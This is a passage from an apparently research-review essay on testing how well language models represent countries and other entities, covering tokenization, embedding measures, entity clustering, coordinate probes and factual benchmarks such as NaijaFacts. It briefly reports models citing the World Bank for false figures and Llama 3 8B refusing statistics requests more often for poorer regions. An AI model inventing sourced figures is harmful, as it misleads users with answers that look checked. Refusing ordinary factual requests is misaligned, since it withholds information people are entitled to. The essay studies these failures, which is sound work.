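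The number of tokens also depends on how someone types the name. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. A guarantee would presumably cover Hawaii however a user types its name.

### Whether splitting a name does harm

A model has to reassemble a split word before it can make much use of it. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this by artificially splitting English words that have their own token, then comparing the model's late internal state for the split word with its state for the whole one. In Llama 2, most of the reassembly starts in the second of 32 layers. Attention, which carries information between positions in a text, sends a signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the next part of the layer combines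 the two. When Busigin and Pinter copied the attention signal from "po" + "or" into a run on "err" + "or", the model's state moved towards the one for "poor". They found the same two stages in twelve models.

A model can reassemble a word from one split but fail on another with the same number of pieces. Given "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", as it did for the whole word. Given "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", evidently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". A consistency test would score both splits the same.

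Busigin and Pinter predicted from the early layers whether reassembly would succeed, scoring 0.94 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They trained and tested the predictor on words that also exist as single tokens, which limits its use as a check on covered names. BERT has no single token for "Andorra" to compare with, and the same is true of most of the names that a guarantee is meant to help.

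Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using the name itself as the right answer. They took the model's internal state at the last token of a name in a news sentence and fed it back into the model in place of ordinary text, alongside a trained vector that prompts the model to write out a name. The model succeeded if it wrote exactly the original name. In the test, 87% of the names had two or more tokens.

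The best models, with up to 7 billion parameters, recovered up to 65% of the names from that single state. One of these models recovered only 9% of arbitrary three-token sequences, so the ability seems specific to names. When the model could also see the original sentence, it recovered 93% of names and 19% of arbitrary sequences. Morand and colleagues then grouped the names by number of tokens and by frequency in a large public collection of training text. Frequency was the main factor in whether the model could recover a name. The number of tokens mattered less, although rare names also tend to have more tokens. A guarantee that only equalised the number of tokens per name would therefore leave the larger effect of frequency unaddressed.

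Tokenization still has its own effect. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compares strings just above and just below the arbitrary cutoff for inclusion in a model's vocabulary. These strings are about equally common, so any jump in their probability at the cutoff must come from having a token. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, having its own token made a string up to 17 times as probable. At 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7. Both figures are averages over all kinds of strings, and current models are far larger, so the effect on country names today is unknown.

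Word splitting is less closely linked to wrong answers. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) found that three of four models had more split words in the geography questions they got wrong than in those they got right. The fourth, a version of Llama, showed the opposite pattern. Pawar and colleagues call poor tokenization a weak cause of errors, and their comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of word rarity.

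Models recognize some names least well when the name is a single token. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) asked models to pick out the name of a place from a passage. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 found 81% of Arab places and 96% of Western ones, while in English it found about 99% of both. Many Arab place names are also everyday Arabic words, and common words get a single token, so the place and the word share one. The nearest English equivalent might be "Turkey" or "Chad". Performance was lowest on place names with one token, especially those with a second meaning, and improved as the number of tokens rose. These results count against the 2022 suggestion of a dedicated token for every country, unless the tokenizer can distinguish the country from other meanings of its name.

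A token is also of little use if it rarely appears in the training text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched the vocabularies of more than twenty models for such under-trained tokens and typically confirmed that 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained. Some of these tokens were fragments of internet usernames, which were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but almost absent from the training text. Under-trained tokens can cause garbled output. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that three models for writing code still have them. A developer who gave each of 10,000 covered names its own token without adding training text about them could make the model handle some of those names worse.

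### Parity-aware encoding and its cost

Although no one has designed a tokenizer for fairness between entities, there is one for fairness between languages. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed a single rule of the algorithm. Ordinary byte-pair encoding merges the pair that is most frequent in the whole sample, which favours whichever language dominates it. The parity-aware version first finds the language that it currently compresses worst, and then merges the most frequent pair in that language's text. It aims for the list of merges m that maximises

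min over languages ℓ of CR(ℓ, m)

where CR, the compression rate, is the amount of text divided by the number of tokens needed to encode it. The text has to be the same sentences in translation, because otherwise a difference in compression might only reflect a difference in content.

Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens and approaches 1 as a single language accounts for nearly all of them. The coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007 across 30 languages, while the average number of tokens per word rose by about 2%, from 3.99 to 4.08. They also trained models with 3 billion parameters, using a milder variant that makes half its merges by the ordinary rule. Scores rose in 14 of 22 languages and fell in 6, but most of the differences were within the margin of error.

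Lee and colleagues, who did not help design the method, found greater drawbacks. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 11 languages used in Southeast Asia, including English and Chinese. Parity-aware encoding reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.220 to 0.028, but it increased the token count of the same training text from 72 billion to 82 billion and training time from 68 hours to 87. Their text was about 90% English, which probably explains much of the difference, since giving English fewer merges splits most of the text into more tokens. Accuracy was significantly lower on two of three English tests.

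More surprisingly, the parity-aware model also had slightly lower average scores on all three multilingual tests and on translation in both directions. Speakers of Lao or Khmer would pay less to use such a model, since providers usually charge by the token, but these results don't suggest that they would get better answers. Lee and colleagues still recommend it as a default. They also found that parity got worse as the vocabulary grew, because the rule helps only the worst-off language and does not stop English from gaining more merges.

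The same rule could work on names. At each step, the algorithm would find the covered name with the most tokens and make a merge that shortens it. Nobody appears to have tested this. One likely problem is that byte-pair encoding normally doesn't merge across a space, so "Sao Tome and Principe" could never have fewer than four tokens, and the algorithm would keep choosing it to no effect. Foroutan and colleagues had a similar problem with languages they could compress no further, and had to limit how often the algorithm could choose the same one. *MUTANT* (2025) describes a tokenizer that allows tokens of several words in the last tenth of its vocabulary and produced fewer under-trained tokens than an ordinary one, so single tokens for long names may be workable. But 10,000 names with one token each would fill about 8% of a vocabulary of 128,000, not counting the fragments that merging leaves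 behind.

Consistency is a poor basis for a guarantee because a model that represents every entity well could still fail the test, and a developer could, with some effort, pass it without improving how the model represents any entity. Token counts are still worth publishing for different languages, because they affect what people pay, and for names, as an easy way to spot those that may be rare in the training text.

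### Why cosine similarity misleads

The people who designed the 2022 test of distinctiveness also supplied part of the case against it. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), a companion paper that Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues wrote with Dallas Card, compared cosine similarity in BERT with human judgement. One of its datasets consists of about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, and experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences. For the most frequent tenth of the words, the experts judged that 54% of the pairs had the same meaning. Using cosine similarity, with the cutoff that worked best overall, gave a figure of 25%.

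The effect remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of meanings a word has, and it also appeared between different words that people had rated for similarity. They attribute it to how widely BERT's embeddings of a word vary across sentences, which increases with the word's frequency. For 39,621 words, the radius of the smallest ball containing ten embeddings of a word had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of its frequency. When a word's embeddings are more spread out, fewer of them fall within any fixed angle of another word, so the cosine is lower even where people see no difference in meaning.

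For countries, this means that France would look more distinct than Haiti even if BERT distinguished both equally well. The companion paper cites the country study as an example of how frequency can distort representation, but part of the measured gap may come from cosine similarity itself. The size of that part is hard to estimate because nobody has collected human ratings of how similar pairs of countries are. A simple correction for frequency is not enough either. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a model that predicted human ratings from cosine similarity, the share of variance explained rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

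Older systems that give each word one fixed embedding have the opposite distortion. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) randomly shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, which destroyed every trace of meaning but kept word frequencies intact, and trained these systems on the result. Frequent words still came out more similar to one another. Replacing cosine with straight-line distance didn't remove the distortion. A minimum standard based on either measure could thus favour rich countries in one model and poor ones in another for reasons unrelated to what the models had learned.

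Equal distinctness would not be a good target even with a perfect measure of similarity. Suppose a model gave each country 768 random numbers. In so many dimensions, two random lists are nearly always close to perpendicular, so every pair of countries would have a cosine near 0. All countries would be equally distinct, and almost as distinct as possible, even though the model had learned nothing about them.

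A target that allowed for real similarity between countries, such as Norway and Sweden, would need an agreed scale, and there is none. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, for example, are neighbours whose economies both depend partly on cocoa, but Ghana's official language is English and Côte d'Ivoire's is French. People's ratings of such pairs would supply a scale, as they do for ordinary words, but raters who know little about West Africa may well see its countries as very similar. The test would then reward a model for representing those countries as too similar, which is the problem that worried Zhou and colleagues.

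### Sorting mentions by entity

Whether two mentions refer to the same thing is a question with a right answer, and Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, built a test on it. They collected sentences in which annotations link each name to a particular entity, and recorded the model's internal state at every mention. If the model keeps entities apart, the mentions of one entity should form a cluster with few outsiders in it. The test scores this with two numbers:

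purity = mentions of the entity in its cluster / all mentions in the cluster

inverse purity = mentions of the entity in its cluster / all mentions of the entity

Suppose a text mentions Niger 10 times, and the cluster around the average of those mentions contains 9 of them along with 3 mentions of Nigeria. Purity is 9/12, or 0.75, and inverse purity is 9/10, or 0.9. F1 combines the two into a single score, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.82 here. Purity falls when a model confuses Niger with Nigeria, and inverse purity falls when it treats two names for Niger as different countries.

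Sakata and colleagues tested GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, averaging F1 over levels of difficulty. The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 for ambiguous names, which can refer to several entities, and between 0.66 and 0.8 for entities with several names. They did clearly worse when an entity's names had little in common. For example, the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, scored only 0.5 in Llama 2. The model needs context to separate entities that share a name. In the smaller Llama 2, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the American state were mixed together at the input but clearly separate by layer 8. Better separation also went with better word prediction, so the score seems to reflect something the model uses.

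A list of significant entities raises difficulties because some entities have several names and some names are shared by several entities. Eswatini and Swaziland should fall into one cluster because they are the same country, and the eight Colorado Rivers should fall into eight. The method also gives each entity a score, which a minimum standard needs, and works for names of any number of tokens.

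Random numbers also score almost perfectly on this test if there are enough dimensions, so Sakata and colleagues first reduced each state to 20 numbers, which brings the score for random numbers close to zero. Their method finds the directions that best separate the labelled entities. An auditor should choose those directions using one set of mentions and score a different set, or the score may be too high. The score also depends on which entities are compared, since Niger is easy to tell apart from Peru. The comparison set should therefore be the same for every model and include the entities most likely to be confused, such as the two Congos.

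The larger gap is in the evidence, because Sakata and colleagues left out entities with fewer than five mentions and did not break down their main results by region or wealth. The exclusion probably removed many of the entities that most need protection. Whether poor countries do worse on this test than rich ones is still unknown, and is probably the most useful question to settle next. If existing text mentions an entity too few times, auditors could write test sentences that mention it.

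### Reading coordinates from a model

A place's coordinates are another kind of right answer to test a model against. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) used a dataset of 39,504 places. They put each place's name in a short question about its location and recorded the model's internal state at the name's last token. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that predicts latitude and longitude from that state, on 80% of the places and measured its error on the rest. They did this for models ranging from very small ones to Llama 2.

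Larger models did better on every continent, but their errors were distributed more unequally across countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Godey and colleagues conclude that larger models are more geographically biased. Errors were greatest in Oceania, South Asia and South America. They had a mild negative correlation with the frequency of the country's name in the training text and no correlation with the population of the place.

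That conclusion needs qualifying for a minimum standard. Suppose that a small model misplaces towns in one country by 1,000 kilometres and towns in another by 2,000, and that a larger model reduces these errors to 300 and 900. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.25, even though both errors are smaller and the gap between them has narrowed. If the standard allowed an error of up to 1,000 kilometres, only the larger model would meet it for both countries. Increasing a model's size can therefore help it meet a minimum standard while making its errors less equal by the Gini measure.

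Some of the regional gap may also come from the probe. It is a single formula fitted to all places at once, which favors the regions with the most places. It also treats longitude as a straight line, so two nearby points in the Pacific, at 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west, count as 358 degrees apart. That could explain part of Oceania's poor result. But newer models also show a regional gap in tests that use only their answers. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) reports that models were worse at recovering travel routes in the Global South, with differences of up to 50% between Africa and North America.

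### Which tests could carry a floor

Only some of these tests have a right answer. Most of the tests require the model's weights (its parameters), or at least access to the internal states computed from them.

| Test | Right answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | None | Tokenizer |
| Cosine similarity between names | None | Weights |
| Recovering a name from the internal state | The name itself | Weights |
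| Sorting mentions by entity | Same entity or different | Weights |
| Coordinates | Position on the map | Weights |

Sorting mentions is the best candidate for a minimum standard because it applies to every type of entity and measures what distinctiveness was presumably meant to capture. Coordinates are a useful addition for places.

Recovering an entity's name from the model's internal states is a less suitable test, because it scores exact spelling, and a higher score can come with a loss of meaning. Morand and colleagues count an output of "New York City" as a failure when the text had "NYC". They also found that averaging the states of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover but made related facts, such as which country a landmark is in, harder to recover.

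Outsiders can run only the token count on a closed model, and it is the least informative test. Pawar and colleagues left closed models out of their study because their measures needed embeddings and token probabilities, and *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), which tests models for geographic bias, notes that the weights of closed models are not available. Only the developer, or an auditor the developer admits, could check whether a closed model meets an internal floor. The research on sorting and recovering names used models of at most 13 billion parameters, so a developer would have to find out what scores a current model can reach before promising any.

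## Testing what a model knows and says about an entity

Most internal tests require a model's weights, but anyone with an account can question a chatbot. Questions also test recognizability better than the blanks that Zhou and colleagues used, because a model that writes whole answers can produce "Côte d'Ivoire" as well as "France", while BERT could fill each blank with only a single token. A question can also ask for facts about a country as well as its name. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2022 study as a precedent for judging models by the facts they recall about a nation. But there are far more facts about a country than names for it, and its score depends heavily on which facts the tester picks.

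### Questions with official answers

One solution is to ask for facts that exist for nearly every country. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and carbon dioxide emissions, and found consistent regional disparities. The workshop version (Moayeri and Feizi, 2024) put error rates for Sub-Saharan Africa at 1.5 times those for North America. Some models cited the World Bank for false figures, which is worse than an ordinary mistake because the answer looks as if someone has checked it.

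*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) instead tested nine models on events in the news, using about 17,000 English questions generated from the sources that Wikipedia cites in its yearly lists of events. Most of the questions were about 22 countries. For twelve countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points, for countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some of the models finished training before the latest events happened, but the largest gap was still 40 points for events before 2023. For those earlier events, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with GDP and only 0.15 with population. This pattern closely resembles the one in BERT, although some countries had few questions (about 31 for the Congo).

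### NaijaFacts

The low Nigerian scores that Afolabi and colleagues reported come from the most careful comparison of this kind. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the total fertility rate, and translated them into English. Afolabi and colleagues then asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, taking nearly all the answers from official sources in the country concerned. Five languages and three countries made 1,500 items for each model. If a model gives the right figure in English but not in Yorùbá, the language is the problem, but a model that fails in every language probably lacks the fact.

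The eight models were three strong American models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6), two from China, one from France, and two small ones that developers had adapted to Nigerian languages. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Questions about | In English | In Nigerian Pidgin | In Hausa | In Igbo | In Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
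| United States | 50.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% |

Accuracy depends more on the country than on the language. In English, scores are about 30 points lower for Nigeria than for the United Kingdom or the United States, while scores on Nigerian questions are 9 points lower in Yorùbá than in English. No model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language. The three American models scored 28–29% on Nigeria in English but 66–79% on the other two countries, so the gap is wider in the best models than on average. The two adapted models got only 15% and 11% of the Nigerian questions right in English, which suggests that training a small model on Nigerian languages doesn't teach it Nigerian statistics.

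Afolabi and colleagues also checked whether models knew the answers but couldn't express them in the Nigerian languages. They kept the questions in those languages and requested answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points in every language, and they conclude that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know the fact. The test rules out trouble with writing the answer, but the conclusion goes too far because the model still had to understand a question in Yorùbá. One of the paper's examples asks for the age range of the women interviewed in a national survey. All eight models got it right in English but only four did in Yorùbá, so the other four knew the fact and still failed.

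Afolabi and colleagues also infer that online prominence can't explain Nigeria's deficit, because the models scored the United States and the United Kingdom almost equally even though the United States is far more present online. Prominence could still explain the deficit if it matters only up to a point and both countries are well past it.

The 100 Nigerian answers also have limited variety, since 81 of them come from one report, the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. Models got 8.6% of those right, compared with 59.8% of eleven questions about the statistical system itself, such as what an abbreviation stands for, so those eleven questions supplied about two fifths of all the right answers on Nigeria. Without them, Nigeria's average over the five languages would fall from about 15% to about 10%, though the British and American scores would presumably fall too. Afolabi and colleagues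 argue that the survey's recency is not the problem, because the models did no better on the 2006 census. But only three questions concern that census, and the survey's final report dates from 2025, which may have been too late for some of the models' training data.

None of this makes a 30-point gap go away. It does mean that the gap concerns one kind of fact, and mostly one publication.

### How the choice of questions decides who passes

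The second half of NaijaFacts makes the same point on a larger scale. Afolabi and colleagues built 118 to 125 English questions for each of the 54 African countries and put them to Claude Opus 5. It correctly answered 96% of the questions on culture, 98% of those on politics and 26% of those on statistics. The model could almost always name capitals, leaders and landmarks but knew few of the figures that national statistical offices publish.

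Suppose a guarantee required 60% accuracy for every country. All 54 countries would fail, with accuracy ranging from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco. Overall accuracy was only 40% because statistics make up four fifths of the questions. If the guarantee counted only the 1,331 questions on culture and politics, nearly every country would pass, because the model got only about 44 of them wrong. Giving the three subjects equal weight would produce an average of 73%. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on which questions count, so a developer who could choose them after seeing the results could set a guarantee that the model already meets.

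Part of the difference arises because models are worse at numerical questions in general, not just those about Africa. Afolabi and colleagues cite a test on American counties in which models got 56.8% of narrative questions right but less than 15.5% of numerical ones. A floor based on statistics would therefore be harder to meet for every country, including rich ones.

The choice of questions can even reverse the usual order. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 8,640 questions in French from a website for quiz nights. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. By the paper's averages, 29 of the 30 did better on questions about Africa than on questions about Europe. North American models averaged 61% on Africa and 53% on Europe. Mosolova and Seddah attribute this partly to the topics. The African questions included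 Ancient Egypt and famous cities, which every encyclopedia covers, while the European ones included French cheeses, Belgian beers and forgotten comedians. The result reflects what French quiz writers find interesting in each continent more than how well the models represent it.

Tanwar and colleagues controlled the topics more tightly. They asked models multiple-choice questions about nine countries, covering the dates of wars, the birth years of leaders, and the locations of national parks and World Heritage sites. Some models did better on India, China and Japan than on Germany or Spain. Most of the models are old, and the nine countries are all large or rich, so we can infer little from the finding about countries such as Chad. But it is evidence against assuming that every Western country is well represented and every other country poorly.

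General benchmarks can also mislead because their questions are unevenly distributed. SimpleQA, a widely used OpenAI test of short factual questions, has 362 questions that refer to the Global South. According to *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of the test, 128 of these are about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. A Colombian score from SimpleQA would measure little besides knowledge of founding dates. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on questions whose answers are lists and found that the models did worst on African and Asian content. But 78% of its questions concern North America, so a model could improve its overall score considerably while getting worse on Africa.

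A better question set would include facts that people in a country need to know. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It collects school exams, professional tests, driving tests and other local material from 86 countries in 91 languages. It separates widely documented facts about a place, such as major historical events, from facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and minor historical figures. Four leading commercial models were on average 14.5 points less accurate on the local facts. Even the best of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 86.4% on the widely documented facts and 75.2% on the local ones.

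That drop partly reflects the definition of a local item, which is one that the annotator, usually GPT-5.5, judged hard to find in English reference works. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5's labels 76% of the time. The finding is still useful because a minimum standard based on famous facts would miss these failures. Romanou and colleagues also looked for questions on which 23 models as a group did no better than guessing, both in the original language and in English. These made up 13.6% of the questions about particular places. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. Unlike NaijaFacts, these are multiple-choice questions on many subjects, so Nigeria's poor results don't depend on one survey report.

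### Encoded facts and recalled facts

A model may answer wrongly because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but doesn't produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark designed to tell these cases apart. It consists of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking a subject to an object that appears later in the text.

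Two tasks test whether a model has encoded the fact. In both, the model sees the article up to the point where the object appears, typically about 100 words. It must then either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. Four further questions, asked without the article, test whether the model can recall the fact. Two of them ask for the object and two, called reverse questions, ask for the subject. The model answers everything eight times, and each question q receives a grade:

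g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It counts as known if the grade is above 0.5 on all four of the other questions.

Suppose a model is tested on the fact that the writer Wole Soyinka was born in Abeokuta, and it completes the sentence correctly in 7 of 8 attempts. When asked where Soyinka was born, it answers correctly in 6 of 8 attempts with one wording and 7 of 8 with another. When asked which Nobel laureate was born in Abeokuta, it answers correctly in 5 of 8 attempts with one wording and 3 of 8 with another. The last grade is 3/8, or 0.375, so the fact is encoded but not known.

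Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking, the intermediate text that many current models generate before they answer. With thinking, the best models recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall without it, but at most 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded. Even with thinking, the models could not recall about 11–12% of the facts.

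The difference between encoding a fact and recalling it was clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking narrowed this gap from 21 points to 12.5. Smaller models more often failed to encode the facts at all. The smallest version of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, failed to encode 85% of them, and the largest 23%. A small model may therefore fall below a floor because it hasn't encoded the facts, while a large model may do so because it can't recall facts it has encoded.

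Part of the gap between 95% and 70% comes from the two definitions, since a model needs only one success to encode a fact but four to know it. GPT-5, for example, directly recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject, and a fact counted as known only if the model passed in both directions. Models had no such trouble with reverse questions in multiple-choice form. A minimum standard based on multiple-choice questions would therefore miss this weakness, even though chatbot users rarely supply the options.

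The 2022 recognizability test was closer to a test of encoding than of recall, because its sentences came from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training data. A model might still have difficulty naming a country that passed the test when asked an ordinary question.

### Are Nigeria's statistics absent or hard to recall?

WikiProfile and NaijaFacts seem to disagree about why models get facts wrong. Calderon and colleagues attribute most of the strongest models' errors to recall, while Afolabi and colleagues say that most of the Nigerian facts are absent from the models. Afolabi and colleagues cite WikiProfile and suggest that asking for answers in English also separates missing facts from failed recall, but it does not, because changing the language of the answer gives the model no more help in finding the fact. An encoding test would show the model the survey report up to the missing figure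 and ask it to continue. Without such a test, NaijaFacts cannot rule out that the models stored the figures but failed to produce them.

Still, absence from the training data is a plausible explanation. WikiProfile covers only Wikipedia, which most developers train on and which presents facts in sentences. The Nigerian figures are in the tables of a PDF report. As Afolabi and colleagues point out, training text is mostly running prose, so a publicly available statistic may hardly appear in it. Scores on rare Wikipedia facts, though low, were also much higher than those on the Nigerian survey. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 63% of the rare facts it had encoded, whereas the models in NaijaFacts averaged below 10% on the survey.

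ListQA offers some indirect support, since its answers come from Wikipedia tables. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran scored each list from 0 to 100, lowering the score for missing or invented entries. The best model without thinking, GPT-5.4, averaged 36.5, and the best with thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 60.7. When given the relevant Wikipedia page, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6 to 84.7. The models could evidently read the tables and organise the answers, so their difficulty was producing the facts from memory. But lists are harder than single facts, and ListQA also has no encoding test, so it can't distinguish facts that a model never stored from facts that it failed to recall.

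Profiling one leading model on all of WikiProfile costs about $500, so the missing experiment might cost about $25 for 100 Nigerian facts. It would be harder to rule out guessing. In a table of fertility rates by state, a model can infer a good deal about the next row from the earlier ones, so the test would need made-up tables, or figures published after training, to measure how often a model guesses such a row correctly.

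Whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but can't recall it affects the remedy more than the standard. Someone in Kano who asks for a vaccination rate isn't helped by a figure the model has stored but can't produce. The minimum standard should therefore apply to recall, under the conditions in which people use the model, including whether thinking is on. Testing whether the model has encoded the fact is still useful for choosing a remedy. If it hasn't, the developer has to add text to the training data or have the model look the fact up, but if it has, better training in answering questions may be enough.

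### Which language to ask in

A guarantee also has to specify the language of the test, and the evidence conflicts on which language gives better results. In NaijaFacts, English gave the best average results on all three countries. In INCLUDE-2.0, the four commercial models scored 4 to 10 points higher in the local language than in English on questions about particular places, but 18 of 20 open-weight models did better in English.

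Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, offer a way to make sense of this. A model might find local facts more easily in the local language but also understand that language less well, and a plain accuracy score mixes the two effects. They compared about 80 models in 13 languages on two kinds of question, one about local culture and one with no connection to any place. For each kind, they estimated how much better or worse the model did in the local language than in English. The second comparison measures command of the language, so subtracting it from the first leaves the effect on access to local facts:

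knowledge gap = gap on local questions − gap on general questions

Results are in log-odds, where 0 is an even chance. For French, the average gap was +0.42 on local questions and −0.37 on general ones. The difference between them, the knowledge gap, was +0.79, enough to raise an even chance of a right answer to about 69%. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations, even though English often gave the higher score.

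NaijaFacts shows no clear sign of such an advantage for Yorùbá on Nigerian facts. Models answered 56% as many questions about Nigeria correctly in Yorùbá as in English. The ratio was about the same for questions about the United Kingdom (56%) and the United States (53%). The most likely reason for the lack of advantage is that Nigeria publishes its official statistics in English, which leaves little Yorùbá text for a model to learn them from. The questions in the other two studies, by contrast, came largely from local exams, in the languages used to teach the material.

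Neither study answers the question for the languages that most need protection. Zhang and colleagues included no language from Sub-Saharan Africa, and they dropped any model that scored below 35% on any part of the test. Romanou and colleagues covered 32 African languages, but GPT-5.5 produced the English versions without a full human check, and a poor translation would make the local language look better by comparison. Almeida and colleagues found that the choice of language changed accuracy by less than 3 points on average in 10 of 16 countries, but accuracy dropped sharply in Amharic and Tok Pisin, the language they used for Papua New Guinea.

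Evaluators should test a model on each entity both in English and in the languages of the people concerned, and report the scores separately. A high English score for Ethiopia doesn't help someone who asks in Amharic, but a low Amharic score alone wouldn't show whether the model lacks the facts or doesn't know enough Amharic.

### Portrayal, omission and refusals

A model could answer every factual question about Syria correctly and still write demeaning stories about Syrians. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) examined the cultural details that models add when a prompt mentions a nationality. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, used stereotypes most often in stories about Australians and Americans, but raters found those stereotypes mostly inoffensive. The average rating was on the offensive side for stereotypes about 19 countries, mostly in Africa and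 West Asia, and was worst for Tunisia and Syria. Counting stereotypes would therefore rank the countries in nearly the wrong order, so a useful test has to include people's ratings of how offensive each stereotype is.

Newer models still have this problem. *StereoTales* (2026) tested 23 models, including recent commercial ones, on open-ended writing in several languages, and all of them produced a substantial number of harmful associations. Twelve of them, for instance, linked Jewish characters with financial professions. A guarantee that covers peoples as well as countries therefore also needs a ceiling on harmful portrayals, because a model can meet a minimum for accurate facts about a people and still produce slurs against them.

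Omission is harder to measure because a factual test names the entity or asks for it directly, so it can't show whether a model would mention the entity unprompted. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) traces the concern to communication researchers of the 1970s, who argued that absence from the media amounts to a denial of social existence. It also notes that earlier work on language models had not made omission the main subject of a benchmark.

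Researchers have measured it in particular settings, though. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* describes a 2025 study of how models describe places and recommend travel destinations. That study distinguished omission, where a culture does not appear at all, from simplification, where it appears only in a reduced form. *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, by Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi, examined travel recommendations and stories set in particular places, and found disparities between countries in what five popular models wrote.

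An auditor could test this by asking a model a hundred times for ten African cities worth visiting and counting how often each covered city appears. There is no obvious right number, though. Nobody would expect Bangui to appear as often as Cairo, and recommending all cities equally often would be poor travel advice. A minimum number of mentions makes more sense where leaving something out is plainly an error, such as omitting Tsonga from an answer about South Africa's official languages.

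A refusal can mean that a model lacks the information or that it has the information but leaves it out. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model from Meta, by requesting statistics on many countries. Only 11.4% of the answers contained a factual response, and the model refused more often for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Oceania. The audit did not check whether the factual responses were right, so it can't show whether the refusals were justified. Almeida and colleagues found that Qwen2 72B, a Chinese model, lost more accuracy than any other model when questions weren't in English, largely because it declined to answer more often.

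Scoring rules differ in how they treat refusals. NaijaFacts counts them as wrong, which gives developers a reason to make the model guess. WikiProfile leaves them out of the grade, so a model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would receive a perfect 1, though in practice less than 5% of responses were neither "correct" nor "incorrect". For someone who needs a child mortality rate, an admission of ignorance is better than a false figure but not as good as the right one. A guarantee should report right, wrong and declined answers separately for each entity, because a model that refuses half the questions about Chad and answers the rest correctly has a different fault from one that gets half of them wrong.

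### Answers with search switched on

Most of these studies tested what models produce from memory, but many people now use chatbots that search the web before answering. In a preliminary experiment, Mosolova and Seddah gave two small models a search tool, and both did better on the quiz questions. A product could therefore fail a minimum standard tested from memory alone, even if it usually gives its users the right answer.

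Search also adds its own inequalities. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models drew on less local and less diverse news than search engines did. A model might answer a question about Bolivian politics correctly but rely on a few foreign outlets. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), which included set-ups with retrieval, reports that all the models it studied checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. Local sources may be scarce online, or the system may not choose them.

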